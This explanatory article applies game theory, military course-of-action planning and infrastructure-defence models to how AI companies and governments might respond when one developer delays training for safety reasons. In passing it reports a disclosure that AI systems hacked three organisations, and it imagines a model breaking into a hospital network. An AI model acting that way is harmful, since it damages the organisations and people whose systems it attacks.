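# Anticipating how competitors and governments respond to AI safety measures: scenario and game-theoretic analysis

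## What it means to anticipate a response

Anticipating a response means working out, before acting, what other parties will do once they learn of the action. Military staffs and business strategists have long faced this problem. It also arises in artificial intelligence (AI) safety because developers and governments have competitors. When one of them slows down, discloses an incident or restricts a technology, the others adjust, which can cancel or multiply the benefit. Analysts predict these adjustments using methods that range from listing an opponent's options to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on more than one party.

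Suppose an invented developer, Company A, announces a three-month delay to its next large training run because its safety methods are not ready for the resulting model. Real companies have done similar things. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026), and Anthropic put off its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

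How much the delay improves safety depends largely on people outside Company A. Suppose that without the delay, A would finish its model in June and its nearest rival, Company B, would finish in August. With the delay, A finishes in September. If B matches the delay, it finishes in November, and the first model this strong arrives three months late. If B ignores the delay, the first model arrives in August, only two months late, and comes from a company that took no extra care. B might also exploit the delay by hiring A's restless engineers and signing up its impatient customers, and so finish in July. The first model would then arrive only one month late, and A would have lost its lead to a company that is rushing. Governments can change all of these dates. A legislature could require every company to delay, including B. A ministry worried about foreign competition might instead offer B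 cheap electricity to make up for the lost time.

The delay is one kind of safety-motivated action, meaning a step that a party takes mainly to reduce risks from AI. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several others from 2026. OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Anthropic disclosed in July that its systems had hacked three organisations, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued that the law should require testing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes export controls and investment restrictions, which governments can use to reduce risks, although they also use them to favour their own industries. Each kind of action invites a different response, because a delay gives rivals time, a disclosure gives rivals and regulators information,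 and a proposed law could bind rivals, which gives them a reason to lobby before it passes.

Planners use *opponent* to mean anyone whose response affects whether the action works, hostile or not. Company B is an opponent even if its staff share all of A's fears, and so is a friendly regulator.

### The vocabulary, and two small games

*Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) explains the terms game theorists use for such situations to readers without a background in economics. The *players* are the parties who decide, at first just A and B. Each has two *moves*, pausing for three months or racing, which means developing at full speed. Game theorists call a complete plan, such as "pause, but resume the day B starts a larger run", a *strategy*, and military staffs call it a *course of action*.

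A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, whether for money or any other reason. B's payoff from racing includes its revenue, its fear of a disaster and its founder's vanity. A *best response* is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. When every player's move is a best response to the rest, the moves form a *Nash equilibrium*, and no player can gain by changing only their own move. An equilibrium can still be bad for the players. Two companies that both race and both regret it are in equilibrium if neither would gain by stopping alone.

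In the first game, the left-hand number in each cell is A's payoff and the right-hand number is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, so it doesn't need to predict what B will do. The same is true if B pauses with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always one more. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

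This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

Now exchange the 3s and the 4s.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

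These payoffs would fit companies that each want to win but fear that a rushed model, even their own, could escape control and harm everyone. The best reply to a pause is now a pause (4 against 3), and the best reply to racing is still racing (1 against 0). There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race, and both companies do better in the first. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* or stag hunt. A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to pause. If that probability is *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than one half.

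The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen here. When the rival races, a company that pauses gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. When the rival pauses, a company that also pauses gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. Pausing has the higher expected payoff once *p* exceeds the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, here 1/(1 + 1). If pausing alone would ruin the company, for a payoff of −2, the loss grows to 3 and the threshold rises to three quarters. If a joint pause were instead worth 7, the gain would be 4 and the threshold would fall to one fifth. In the prisoner's dilemma, the better choice depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size.

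Assurance is harder to get when there are more rivals. If the pause works only when three rivals all join, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 51 percent. Company A would be only just justified in pausing, even though each rival is quite likely to cooperate. In practice, the rivals' choices are linked. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), though endorsing a pause is much easier than making one.

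A planner who considers only the most damaging reply to each action would race in both games, because the worst result is 1 for racing and 0 for pausing. This *worst-case planning* suits contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the assurance game, it rules out the better equilibrium. B does well there when A does well, so A has no reason to assume that B will pick the reply that hurts A most.

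### Which game is it?

Watching two companies race does not reveal which game they are in, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. The games differ in whether a company would race if it were *sure* that its rivals had paused, and public statements usually don't settle that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and that signatories acknowledged no single lab could realistically slow down alone. The article described this as a classic prisoner's dilemma, but the petition is consistent with either game, since a lone pauser gets 0 in both tables.

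Writers on AI races disagree about the payoff from building superintelligence first. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay on a discussion forum, argues that no rational actor can choose to pause, however dangerous superintelligence may be, because the first to build it could win permanently and a rival could build it in secret. A commenter replied that if the AI itself might end up in control, a cheater would lose too and so has no reason to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which either side can be right, depending on how bad states believe a loss of control would be. The commenter's point seems strong to me when rivals share the danger and recognise it, but it doesn't apply to a rival who does not believe in the danger.

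B may not be in a dilemma at all. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), both players get a higher payoff in a single round if both play unsafe (2 each) than if both play safe (1 each). The conflict appears only when accumulated risk is counted. If B ignores that risk, it sees nothing to regret in a race, and A's appeals to a common interest will puzzle it.

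In a prisoner's dilemma, B will race even if it fully trusts A to pause, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a legal penalty larger than the advantage of racing alone. In an assurance game, B needs evidence that A and the others have stopped. An analyst who mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game will recommend inspections that confirm A's pause and leave B free to profit from it.

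### Moving first, in the open

Both tables assume that the companies choose without seeing each other's choice. But when A announces a delay, B sees it before responding. This is a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, which is solved by working backwards from the last move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if A pauses, B races because racing gives it 4 rather than 3, and A gets 0. If A races, B races too, and A gets 1. A therefore races, and moving first gains it nothing. In the assurance game, B copies A's move. A gets 4 if it pauses and 1 if it races, so it pauses. A no longer has to guess whether B will pause, because B chooses after seeing A's move.

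Suppose, more realistically, that A has the assurance payoffs but does not know which set B has. Call *q* the chance that B would match a visible pause. Pausing is worth 4*q* to A, and racing is worth 1, since both types of B answer racing with racing. A should therefore pause if *q* is above one quarter, which is much less confidence than A would need if both moved simultaneously.

This analysis assumes that B sees the pause and believes it. If A could quietly restart its training run, or if B suspects that it has, each company again has to guess what the other will do. Anthropic continued smaller internal research during its delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and a wary rival would want to know how much that research was worth. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, studied the same problem in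 airport security, where police commit to a pattern of patrols without knowing whether an attacker is watching. They also note that the leader must know the follower's payoffs, while the follower only has to see what the leader has done, so Company A has to do the research.

When there are several rivals, each one's response can also depend on what it thinks the others know. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who have each heard that their instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else has heard. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that the others know. If A tells B and a third developer, C, about its delay in separate private calls, B cannot count on C having heard, and so cannot count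 on C pausing. A public announcement with the same wording would better assure each of them that the other has heard.

Payoffs are thus only part of what A has to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates uncertainty about the game (the players, their options and their payoffs) from uncertainty about what the other players have done, will do next and are thinking. Company A could know B's finances exactly and still predict wrongly because B's board falsely believes that A's delay is cover for a secret run.

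### Stories and rules

People who think about the future of AI often write scenarios. In one possible scenario, Company A announces its delay in March, but B keeps to its schedule under pressure from investors. In August, B's new model breaks into a hospital network. The legislature holds hearings, and by winter every developer needs a licence to train models.

The story is coherent, but it doesn't explain why B's board kept to its schedule or what would have changed its mind. A *scenario* is a coherent account of what might follow. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* says such accounts help analysts find the branching points that depend on critical choices, but warns that they are not tools for prediction. Detail makes a story vivid, but each added event can only lower the probability of the whole sequence.

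A *game model* is a rule for predicting moves from given payoffs and beliefs. Anyone can change a number in it and see whether the prediction changes, as with the threshold of one half. Researchers have built much more detailed models than the two tables. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models two firms that choose a development speed at every moment. But any such model contains only the moves that its builder put in. A table with the moves "pause" and "race" can't predict that B will hire A's engineers. Somebody has to think of that move first, and writing scenarios is a good way to do so.

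### From options to a tested plan

A full analysis has four steps, and the first is to list the options. For Company B, these include matching the delay, ignoring it, speeding up, poaching staff, and lobbying against any law that would require a similar delay. The second step is to weigh B's resources, which rule out some options and make others easier. For example, B cannot speed up without spare chips. McKinsey Quarterly advises companies to expect rivals with different assets and market positions to react differently to the same event, so a cash-rich conglomerate's response is a poor guide to a start-up's.

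The third step is to predict the choice from payoffs and beliefs, assigning probabilities where the evidence doesn't support a single answer. The fourth is to test the plan against that prediction and against plausible errors in it. Turocy and von Stengel recommend repeating the calculation with different payoffs, since payoffs are the most subjective numbers in it. If A's delay seems sensible only if B is 90 percent likely to match it, A can redesign the delay. A might promise six weeks unconditionally and the rest only if B joins, or invite outside inspectors so that B can confirm A's machines are idle.

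*Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* reports three exploratory studies in which managers thought about their competitors' past and future behaviour but rarely tried to predict how those competitors would react to their own moves. Experienced managers and competitive-intelligence experts attributed this mainly to low expected returns, because information about competitors is hard to get and their behaviour is hard to predict even with it. Company B's executives may likewise choose their response to the delay without considering what Company A would do next.

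## Listing an opponent's possible moves

In armies, an intelligence officer follows a written procedure to predict an opponent's reply. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) introduces the procedure with a scene from *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story about a young British officer who has to hold a South African river crossing against the Boers. A Boer intelligence officer tells his commander that the British lieutenant has 50 soldiers and wants to keep the only crossing fit for wheeled traffic. He then lists what the lieutenant could do: leave the crossing unguarded until the next day, thinking the Boers are still far off; dig in just beyond it; fortify the village that overlooks it; or put his men in the riverbed. The riverbed seems least likely because it breaks every rule of British doctrine, but the intelligence officer keeps it on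 the list because it would be so dangerous to the Boers. He asks for scouts to look at the riverbed and the village.

### From aims to warning signs

A staff with more time begins with the opponent's aims, because they determine how the opponent will use its forces. Company B might want to release the strongest model first, win large corporate customers, or have something to show investors before its money runs out. If it wants corporate customers, it will send salespeople to Company A's clients during the three-month delay and may not care who trains the bigger model.

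The next step is to list the opponent's means. Army analysts write these as short statements of what the enemy can do and by when, such as having a prepared defence ready by 14 May. For Company B, the statement might be that by 1 May it can start a training run twice the size of its last one. Analysts also look for shortages, which can rule out a move the opponent usually favours. The U.S. Army gives the example of a terrorist group that normally uses car bombs as a diversion but has run short of explosives.

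They also work out which jobs a plan requires before deciding who might do them. Any attacker needs a lookout, which could be an infantry platoon with thermal sensors or a civilian with a phone at a third-floor window. If B's plan depends on patient investors, a new funding round would keep them patient, but a showy product launch might too, so an analyst needs to watch for both.

After establishing aims and means, the staff lists every course of action open to the opponent and removes those that fail a set of tests. Colonel O. G. Haywood quoted the US Navy's definitions of three of these tests in the Air University Quarterly Review (1950). A course of action is *suitable* if it would accomplish the mission in time, *feasible* if the available forces could carry it out against opposition, and *acceptable* if the result would be worth what it would take to achieve. The Army adds that each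 one must be *distinguishable* from the others and *complete*, answering who, what, when, where, how and why. Analysts also compare each plan with the enemy's known doctrine.

A list of Company B's possible moves might include buying Company A outright, which isn't feasible if B lacks the money. Releasing an untested model next week is feasible, and whether it is acceptable depends on the downsides B sees for itself. A's staff might wrongly rule it out because they would never do it themselves. Companies have no published doctrine to compare the list with, so A's staff have to use B's record instead, looking at how long B usually tests a model and whether it has ever moved a release date because of a competitor.

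The staff ranks the surviving courses of action from most to least likely and separately marks the one most dangerous to its own plan. The Lightning Press' *Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment (JIPOE)* describes a procedure for all the US services that also ends by labeling the most likely and most dangerous courses. The Army generally expects an enemy to prefer the plan with the most advantage for the least risk, though an enemy may accept a risk to get what it wants. The commander approves a plan built for the most likely reply, with contingencies for the others. How dangerous an enemy's move is depends partly on the commander's own plan. If A is paying for its delay out of current sales, B's raid on its customers could end the delay early, but the raid would do little harm if A had two years of cash in the bank.

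The Army manual says nobody can predict which course the enemy will choose, so the last part of the procedure covers *indicators*, the signs that an opponent has adopted or rejected a particular course. Staffs work out where and when two courses of action would start to look different and send someone to watch. For example, when troops clear lanes through their own minefields, an attack usually follows at once. Heavy radio traffic is a weaker sign, because the enemy may be transmitting to deceive.

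A sign is more useful the more its likelihood differs between an opponent's possible courses of action. Suppose A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B is speeding up. B would have a 60 percent chance of leasing a large block of extra computing capacity if it were speeding up, and a 20 percent chance if it weren't. The probability that B is speeding up and takes the lease is 1/3 × 0.6, or 0.2. The probability that it isn't speeding up but takes the lease is 2/3 × 0.2, or about 0.13. If A sees the lease, it should therefore raise its estimate that B is speeding up to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.13), or about 60 percent. If B is equally likely to post a burst of job advertisements either way, seeing one would leave A's estimate at one in three.

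### Why the opponent should move last

The staff next tests its plan against each enemy plan, one exchange at a time. It writes down an action, the enemy's reaction and its own counteraction, and then judges the position. Officers can do this at a table in an hour, without the players and umpires of a full wargame. The U.S. Army's *Defining Conditions for Success* reproduces a planning manual's form for recording the exchange, with entries for a critical event, the enemy's reaction and the response required from friendly forces.

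The form ends with the staff's own move, which makes almost any plan look better than it is because the enemy's reply is left out. Suppose A announces its delay and B goes after A's customers. A could promise those customers early access to the new model on a fixed date, or it could cut the price of its present model. If the analysis stops there, the promise looks better, worth 3 to A against 2 for the price cut. But B can then ask publicly how A can name a delivery date for a model whose safety work isn't finished. A must either break its promise or rush the safety work, which leaves it with 0. If A had cut its price, B could only have cut its own, leaving A with 1. Once B's reply is counted, the price cut is the better counteraction.

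A and B could keep replying to each other, so the analyst has to stop somewhere. A sensible place is after a move by B, once another exchange would no longer change A's choice. That last move should be one B would want to make. In the assurance game, B's last move is to match the pause, and leaving it out would make the delay look worse than it is.

### Capabilities or intentions

A planner can prepare for everything an opponent is able to do or for what the opponent probably intends to do. American military doctrine in the mid-twentieth century was to plan for the opponent's capabilities. Haywood's 1950 article illustrated the implications with a small table, in which each entry is the result for the commander who picks the row.

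| | Enemy plan 1 | Enemy plan 2 | Enemy plan 3 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own plan 1** | Failure | Excellent | Excellent | Failure |
| **Own plan 2** | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| **Own plan 3** | Excellent | Defeat | Superior | Defeat |

A commander who follows the doctrine takes plan 2, because its worst result is the best of the three. Game theorists call this the *maximin* choice. Haywood pointed out that a player would make the same choice if he had to move first and let his enemy see the move. A commander who plans this way is therefore acting as if the enemy will find out his decision. If he were confident that the enemy had settled on plan 3, he could choose his own plan 3 and expect a superior result, but he would be defeated if the enemy was in fact following plan 2.

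Haywood also gave the same table in numbers, with failure as 0, excellent as 1, good as 0.75, fair as 0.5, defeat as −0.5 and superior as 2. Plan 2 then guarantees at least 0.5. The commander can do better on average by choosing at random, with a one-in-five chance of plan 1 and a four-in-five chance of plan 2. This yields an average of 0.6 against enemy plan 1 (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.75) and against enemy plans 2 and 3 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5). The enemy can know the odds, but the gain depends on it not knowing which plan was drawn. Choosing at random would therefore do little for Company A, which wants everybody to know whether it is delaying.

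Haywood thought the doctrine suited a country that was sure of its superiority. The stronger side can win by playing safe, while the weaker side has to take chances. He doubted that the United States could count on its superiority for much longer, and he noted that the bolder American commanders had never followed the doctrine strictly. The same reasoning applies to companies. A developer with a year's lead can plan its delay on the assumption that B will do the worst it can, but one with a six-week lead that assumes this will probably never delay at all.

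Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, applied the argument to two decisions of the Second World War. In early 1943 the Japanese navy had orders to move troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae, on New Guinea. The Americans knew both ports and the date from radio intercepts (Bainbridge, *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, 2016), but they had to guess the route. The convoy could pass north of New Britain, where forecasters expected rain and poor visibility, or south of it in clearer weather. Either voyage would take three days. General George Kenney, the commander of the Allied air forces in the area, had to decide where to send most of his search aircraft. Haywood measured the result in days of bombing.

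| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south | Fewest days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search north** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Search south** | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Most days** | 2 | 3 | |

Kenney wants many days of bombing and the Japanese commander wants few. Kenney gets at least 2 days if he searches north but may get only 1 if he searches south, so he searches north. The Japanese commander suffers at most 2 days if he sails north but may suffer 3 if he sails south, so he sails north. Switching to the south alone would lose Kenney a day and gain the convoy nothing, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, which gives 2 days of bombing. Both sides did choose north, and Kenney's aircraft sank all eight of the convoy's transports.

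A planner who relied on intentions would have reached the same decision, so the battle can't show which doctrine is better. Let *s* be the chance that the convoy sails south. Searching north gives 2 days of bombing whichever route the convoy takes, and searching south gives an average of 1 × (1 − *s*) + 3*s* = 1 + 2*s* days, so searching south is better only if *s* is above one half. But the northern route is never worse for the Japanese and is better by two days if Kenney searches south, so he had no good reason to think the southern route more likely.

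Haywood's second case does separate them. American armoured forces broke out of Normandy through a narrow gap at Avranches, on 31 July 1944 according to the military writer Steve Ossad. A German counterattack could close the gap and cut off the troops who had gone through. General Omar Bradley, the American commander, could send his reserve back to protect the gap, send it east to harass a German retreat, or hold it where it was for a day and then decide. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the German commander, could attack the gap or withdraw. The table ranks the six outcomes from 1 (worst for Bradley) to 6 (best).

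| | Germans attack the gap | Germans withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| **Reserve returns to the gap** | 2 (the gap holds) | 3 (light pressure on the retreat) |
| **Reserve goes east** | 1 (the Germans close the gap) | 5 (heavy pressure on the retreat) |
| **Reserve waits a day** | 6 (the gap holds and the Germans risk encirclement) | 4 (moderate pressure on the retreat) |

The worst results in the three rows are 2, 1 and 4, so a commander who plans against capabilities keeps his reserve waiting. Von Kluge reasons the same way and withdraws, because an attack could produce a 6 and a withdrawal at worst a 5. Unlike the choices in the Bismarck Sea, these are not an equilibrium, because if Bradley felt sure of a withdrawal, he would send the reserve east and get a 5 instead of a 4. If von Kluge knew the reserve was going east, he would attack. A correct estimate of German intentions would therefore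 have helped Bradley, but a wrong one could have lost him the gap.

Bradley kept his reserve waiting. Von Kluge preferred to withdraw, but Hitler ordered him to attack, and the Allies trapped much of his army near Falaise. An analyst who had modelled von Kluge perfectly would still have predicted the wrong move, because Hitler made the decision. For Company B, an analyst may need to model a large investor rather than the chief executive.

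When Haywood wrote, the public did not know that the Allies had been reading German military ciphers, a source of intelligence they called Ultra. Ravid (1990), in *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, argued that the later disclosure of Ultra affected the core of Haywood's paper because it changed the account of what the commanders knew when they decided. According to Military History Now's *Ultra and Overlord* (2019), the Allies learned from Ultra in the first week of August that German forces were concentrating for what became the attack at Mortain, a short distance from the gap.

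A commander who knows that an attack is coming needs only one column of the table. Holding the reserve is the best choice in that column too, scoring 6 while the alternatives score 2 and 1. Bradley's decision is therefore equally consistent with planning against German capabilities and with having read German orders. Ravid's objection depends on timing, because a warning that arrived after Bradley had placed his reserve could not have guided him. People who study AI companies from outside face the same difficulty. Engineers change employers and investors talk to several firms, so a response that looks like cautious planning may come from a company that knew what its rival would do.

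Filling in such a table is harder than solving it. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, observed that the US Army's planning steps had hardly changed since 1950 and that it still had no official method for valuing the outcome of a battle. He proposed a ten-step method and tried it on the German victory at Tannenberg in 1914. His method assumes that whatever one side gains the other loses, which is tolerable for Tannenberg but wrong for two companies that both fear the same accident.

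Intentions are also easy to misread. An article in The Cove, a professional journal of the Australian Army, criticises planners who guess the enemy's plan, gather intelligence to check the guess, and assume that a match tells them what the enemy wants. It proposes asking separately what the enemy can do, what it wants to do, and how outside conditions will affect both. Company A might find that B has enough chips to speed up, that B's founders fear an accident, and that a licensing law is six months away. The law may matter most, since B could hurry to finish before it takes effect despite its founders' fears.

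### Writing options as yes or no

An analyst who lists an opponent's plans in words tends to write down the ones that come to mind first. In the 1960s and 1970s, the mathematician Nigel Howard developed a more mechanical approach called the *analysis of options*. The analyst lists each party and writes each action it could take as a yes-or-no question. Each full set of answers describes one possible outcome.

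In a simple example, Company B has four options after Company A announces its delay: delay too, speed up a release, court A's customers, and press for binding rules. B can take or skip each option, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16, combinations. If B can't both delay and speed up, the four combinations that include both are ruled out, leaving 12.

| | Neither courts customers nor presses for rules | Courts customers only | Presses for rules only | Does both |
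|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Delays too** | Matches A quietly | Sells its present model harder while training waits | Asks the legislature to make the pause universal | Wants a legal pause and A's clients as well |
| **Speeds up** | Tries to finish first | Offers A's clients an earlier model | Tries to finish before the rules apply | Takes the lead and the clients, then asks for rules |
| **Keeps to its schedule** | Ignores the delay | Treats the delay as a sales opportunity | Won't stop alone but would accept a law | Competes now and supports a law later |

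B might speed up and lobby for rules at the same time. Few people asked to list B's moves would think of this combination, but a company that expects to finish first has a reason to want rules that slow down everyone behind it. A would welcome the lobbying and might mistake it for cooperation.

The same exercise works for governments, though they need different resources. A's home government could make the delay compulsory for every developer, subsidise B, or tighten controls on chip exports. A compulsory delay requires votes in the legislature, inspectors who understand data centres, and probably many months. A subsidy requires money, or spare generating capacity if it takes the form of cheap electricity. Ministers can tighten export controls quickly if they already have the legal power, but they need customs officers for enforcement and help from other countries that make the chips.

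A foreign state could order its own developers to slow down, pay them to go faster, or use its intelligence service to steal A's research. It needs authority over its developers to slow them down, and it will probably want proof that A has stopped. It needs chips, engineers and electricity to speed them up, and skilled hackers or an employee inside A for espionage. A state short of chips can't speed up its developers much by paying them, so it has more reason to try espionage.

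Each government has three options, which make eight combinations. A can delay or not, and B has 12 combinations, so there are 2 × 12 × 8 × 8, or 1,536, possible outcomes. That is too many to think through, so the analyst strikes out the impossible ones and examines a few that matter, such as the present situation and the outcome A hopes for. Following Howard's method, the analyst checks whether any party could improve on each of these outcomes by changing only its own answers. If one could, the analyst looks for a *sanction*, a reply by the others that would leave that party worse off than if it had not changed its answers.

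D. Marc Kilgour, Keith Hipel and Liping Fang turned this into the *graph model for conflict resolution* in the 1980s. Each outcome is a point, and an arrow runs from one point to another if a single party can make that change. Some arrows run only one way. For example, a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. The analyst ranks the outcomes by each party's preferences, which doesn't require exact payoffs, and then tests which outcomes would last.

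The prisoner's dilemma between A and B shows what the arrows add. Suppose both companies are pausing, for 3 each. A could get 4 by racing alone, so mutual pausing is not a Nash equilibrium. But that would leave B with 0, and B could then race too, giving each company 1. If A foresees that reply, it keeps pausing, and so does B for the same reason. The graph model calls the joint pause *sequentially stable*, meaning that if either company could gain by departing, the other has a reply that removes the gain and is in its own interest. Mutual racing is also stable, so neither company would begin a pause alone, though a joint pause could last once reached. For the joint pause to be stable, B must also be able to notice that A has resumed and restart before A gains much. If A could finish its model before B found out, the prospect of B's reply would not deter it.

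### What a list leaves out

People often predict an opponent's moves by imagining themselves in the opponent's place, an error that analysts call *mirror-imaging*. In *EMLCOA 2.0* (short for "enemy's most likely course of action"), Scribner and Terhune gave 23 Marine Corps second lieutenants a paper exercise in which a platoon had to get past a squad of guerrillas. The lieutenants had to write down what the guerrillas would probably do. Their answers were nearly identical and reflected Marine habits. They put the squad on the same hill, overlooking the northern of two bridges, with a quarter of the men on watch, and expected it to retreat after losing a quarter of its strength. All the lieutenants had also chosen their own plan of attack first, and they described an enemy that the plan would beat.

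Scribner and Terhune then had the lieutenants write in the first person as the guerrilla leader. Each described his own strengths and fears and how the guerrillas would see the Marines, guessed the Marines' plan, and planned to wreck it in the least predictable way he could think of. Almost all of them now blew up the northern bridge immediately, since only the Marines needed it. Others lit forest fires or mined the places where helicopters might land. The lieutenants were doing the exercise for the second time, with instructions to be unpredictable, and there were no real guerrillas to compare their answers with. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the first answers were too narrow, but it doesn't show that the second answers were more accurate.

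Company A could try the same thing by asking an employee to write as B's chief executive: "I have nine months of cash. My best engineers came here to beat A. A has just told its customers that its next model will be late." An employee who starts this way is unlikely to conclude that B will pause out of respect for A's reasons. Writing in the first person removes A's habits from the prediction, but a former employee of B would write a better version because they also know B's habits.

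Analysts overlook some moves and list others only to screen them out. A strict test of consistency with doctrine, for example, would have ruled out the riverbed at Duffer's Drift. The analysis of options does not protect against overlooked moves. If A overlooks the chance that B will hire A's engineers, it omits a fifth option and examines 12 combinations instead of 24.

The four combinations struck out earlier are also worth reconsidering. B could delay its largest model and bring forward a smaller one, which would be delaying and speeding up at once. A foreign state could publicly slow its companies while paying for a secret project. An analyst who excludes such combinations as contradictions has assumed that the opponent is one body with one project. An easy precaution is to include an entry for "something else" and give it a probability, so that the probabilities of the other entries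 add up to less than 100%.

Ranking courses of action hides how likely each one is, even when the list is good. A staff would label the first of four "most likely" whether the probabilities were 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent or 35, 25, 20 and 20 percent, but in the second case the enemy will probably do something else. The Army manual asks for as many courses of action as time allows but accepts a minimum of two, the most likely and the most dangerous. A hurried staff will prepare only those two, which may leave out replies that together are more probable than either.

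Which reply ranks as most likely can even depend on how the analyst divides the list. Suppose A gives B a 40 percent chance of speeding up, a 35 percent chance of ignoring the delay and a 25 percent chance of matching it. Speeding up is the most likely reply. But if another analyst splits speeding up into "rents more chips" and "cuts safety testing", at 20 percent each, ignoring the delay becomes the most likely. A's leaders would then prepare for a rival that carries on as before, although the evidence about B hasn't changed.

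## Planning logistics against an opponent who sees the plan

Planners who protect power grids and supply lines often assume that the enemy has studied their defences and will choose the most damaging attack. They use a computer to search for that attack instead of ranking the enemy's possible moves. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, four researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School worked out this kind of worst-case planning in detail. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) sets out their models and applies them to an electricity grid, an oil reserve and a stretch of border.

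Engineers usually test infrastructure against accidents. Grid operators, for example, check that they could still meet all demand after losing any one component. This check can miss a planned attack, because an attacker can cut several lines that would almost never fail on the same day. The US Department of Homeland Security instead used estimates of how likely each target was to be attacked, much as insurers use estimates of how likely storms are. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, objected that an intelligent enemy looks at the defences before choosing a target. The probabilities therefore change as soon as the planner acts on them, because guarding the most likely target makes an attack on another more likely.

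### Three decisions, one inside another

The models start with an operator who runs a system as cheaply as possible, for example by choosing how much power to send along each line. The cost includes a penalty for customers left without power. An *attacker-defender model* adds an attacker who chooses what to destroy, knowing that the operator will then make the best of whatever survives. The operator minimises cost, and the attacker tries to make that minimum as high as possible. A *defender-attacker-defender model* adds a planner who chooses what to protect before either of them acts. The whole problem is then:

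min over *w*, max over *x*, min over *y*, of cost(*w*, *x*, *y*)

Here *w* is the set of defences, *x* is the attack, and *y* is how the operator runs the system afterwards. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The operator finds the cheapest way to run the damaged system, given the defences and the attack. The attacker, who knows the defences, chooses the attack that makes this cost highest. The planner chooses the defences for which that highest cost is lowest. Budgets limit both the planner and the attacker. The operator moves last, but this doesn't make the plan look better than it is, because the attacker has already allowed for the operator's response.

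Suppose two power lines serve Northtown and two others serve Southtown. One line can carry a town's whole load, so a town goes dark only if it loses both. A blackout does 10 units of damage in Northtown and 8 in Southtown. The attacker can attack two lines, and the planner can make two lines invulnerable.

| | Attack on both northern lines | Attack on both southern lines | Attack on one of each | Worst result |
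|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protect nothing** | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| **Protect both northern lines** | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| **Protect both southern lines** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Protect one of each** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst attack on the undefended system hits both northern lines. If the planner protects those two lines, the attacker blacks out Southtown instead of Northtown. Protecting one line to each town costs the same and leaves no worthwhile attack, because the operator can always move a town's load to its protected line.

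A table like this soon becomes too big to write out. There are about 8 billion ways to choose eight lines from the 69 in the researchers' test grid. They therefore let the planner and the attacker take turns. The planner proposes a defence, and the computer finds the worst attack on it and adds that attack to a list. The planner then looks for the defence that does best against every attack on the list. These steps repeat until no new attack does more damage than the planner has already allowed for.

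The planner needs the list because answering only the latest attack would lead to an endless cycle. The planner would protect the northern lines, the attacker would turn south, the planner would protect the southern lines instead, and the attacker would turn north again. With both attacks on the list, the planner has to protect one line to each town.

### Why guarding the obvious targets fails

Brown and colleagues ran their test on an imaginary grid that electrical engineers use to compare methods. They let the attacker cut four lines and the planner protect eight, and they charged $1,000 for every megawatt-hour of unmet demand. The worst attack cost $915,023 an hour with no lines protected and $421,028 an hour with the best eight protected.

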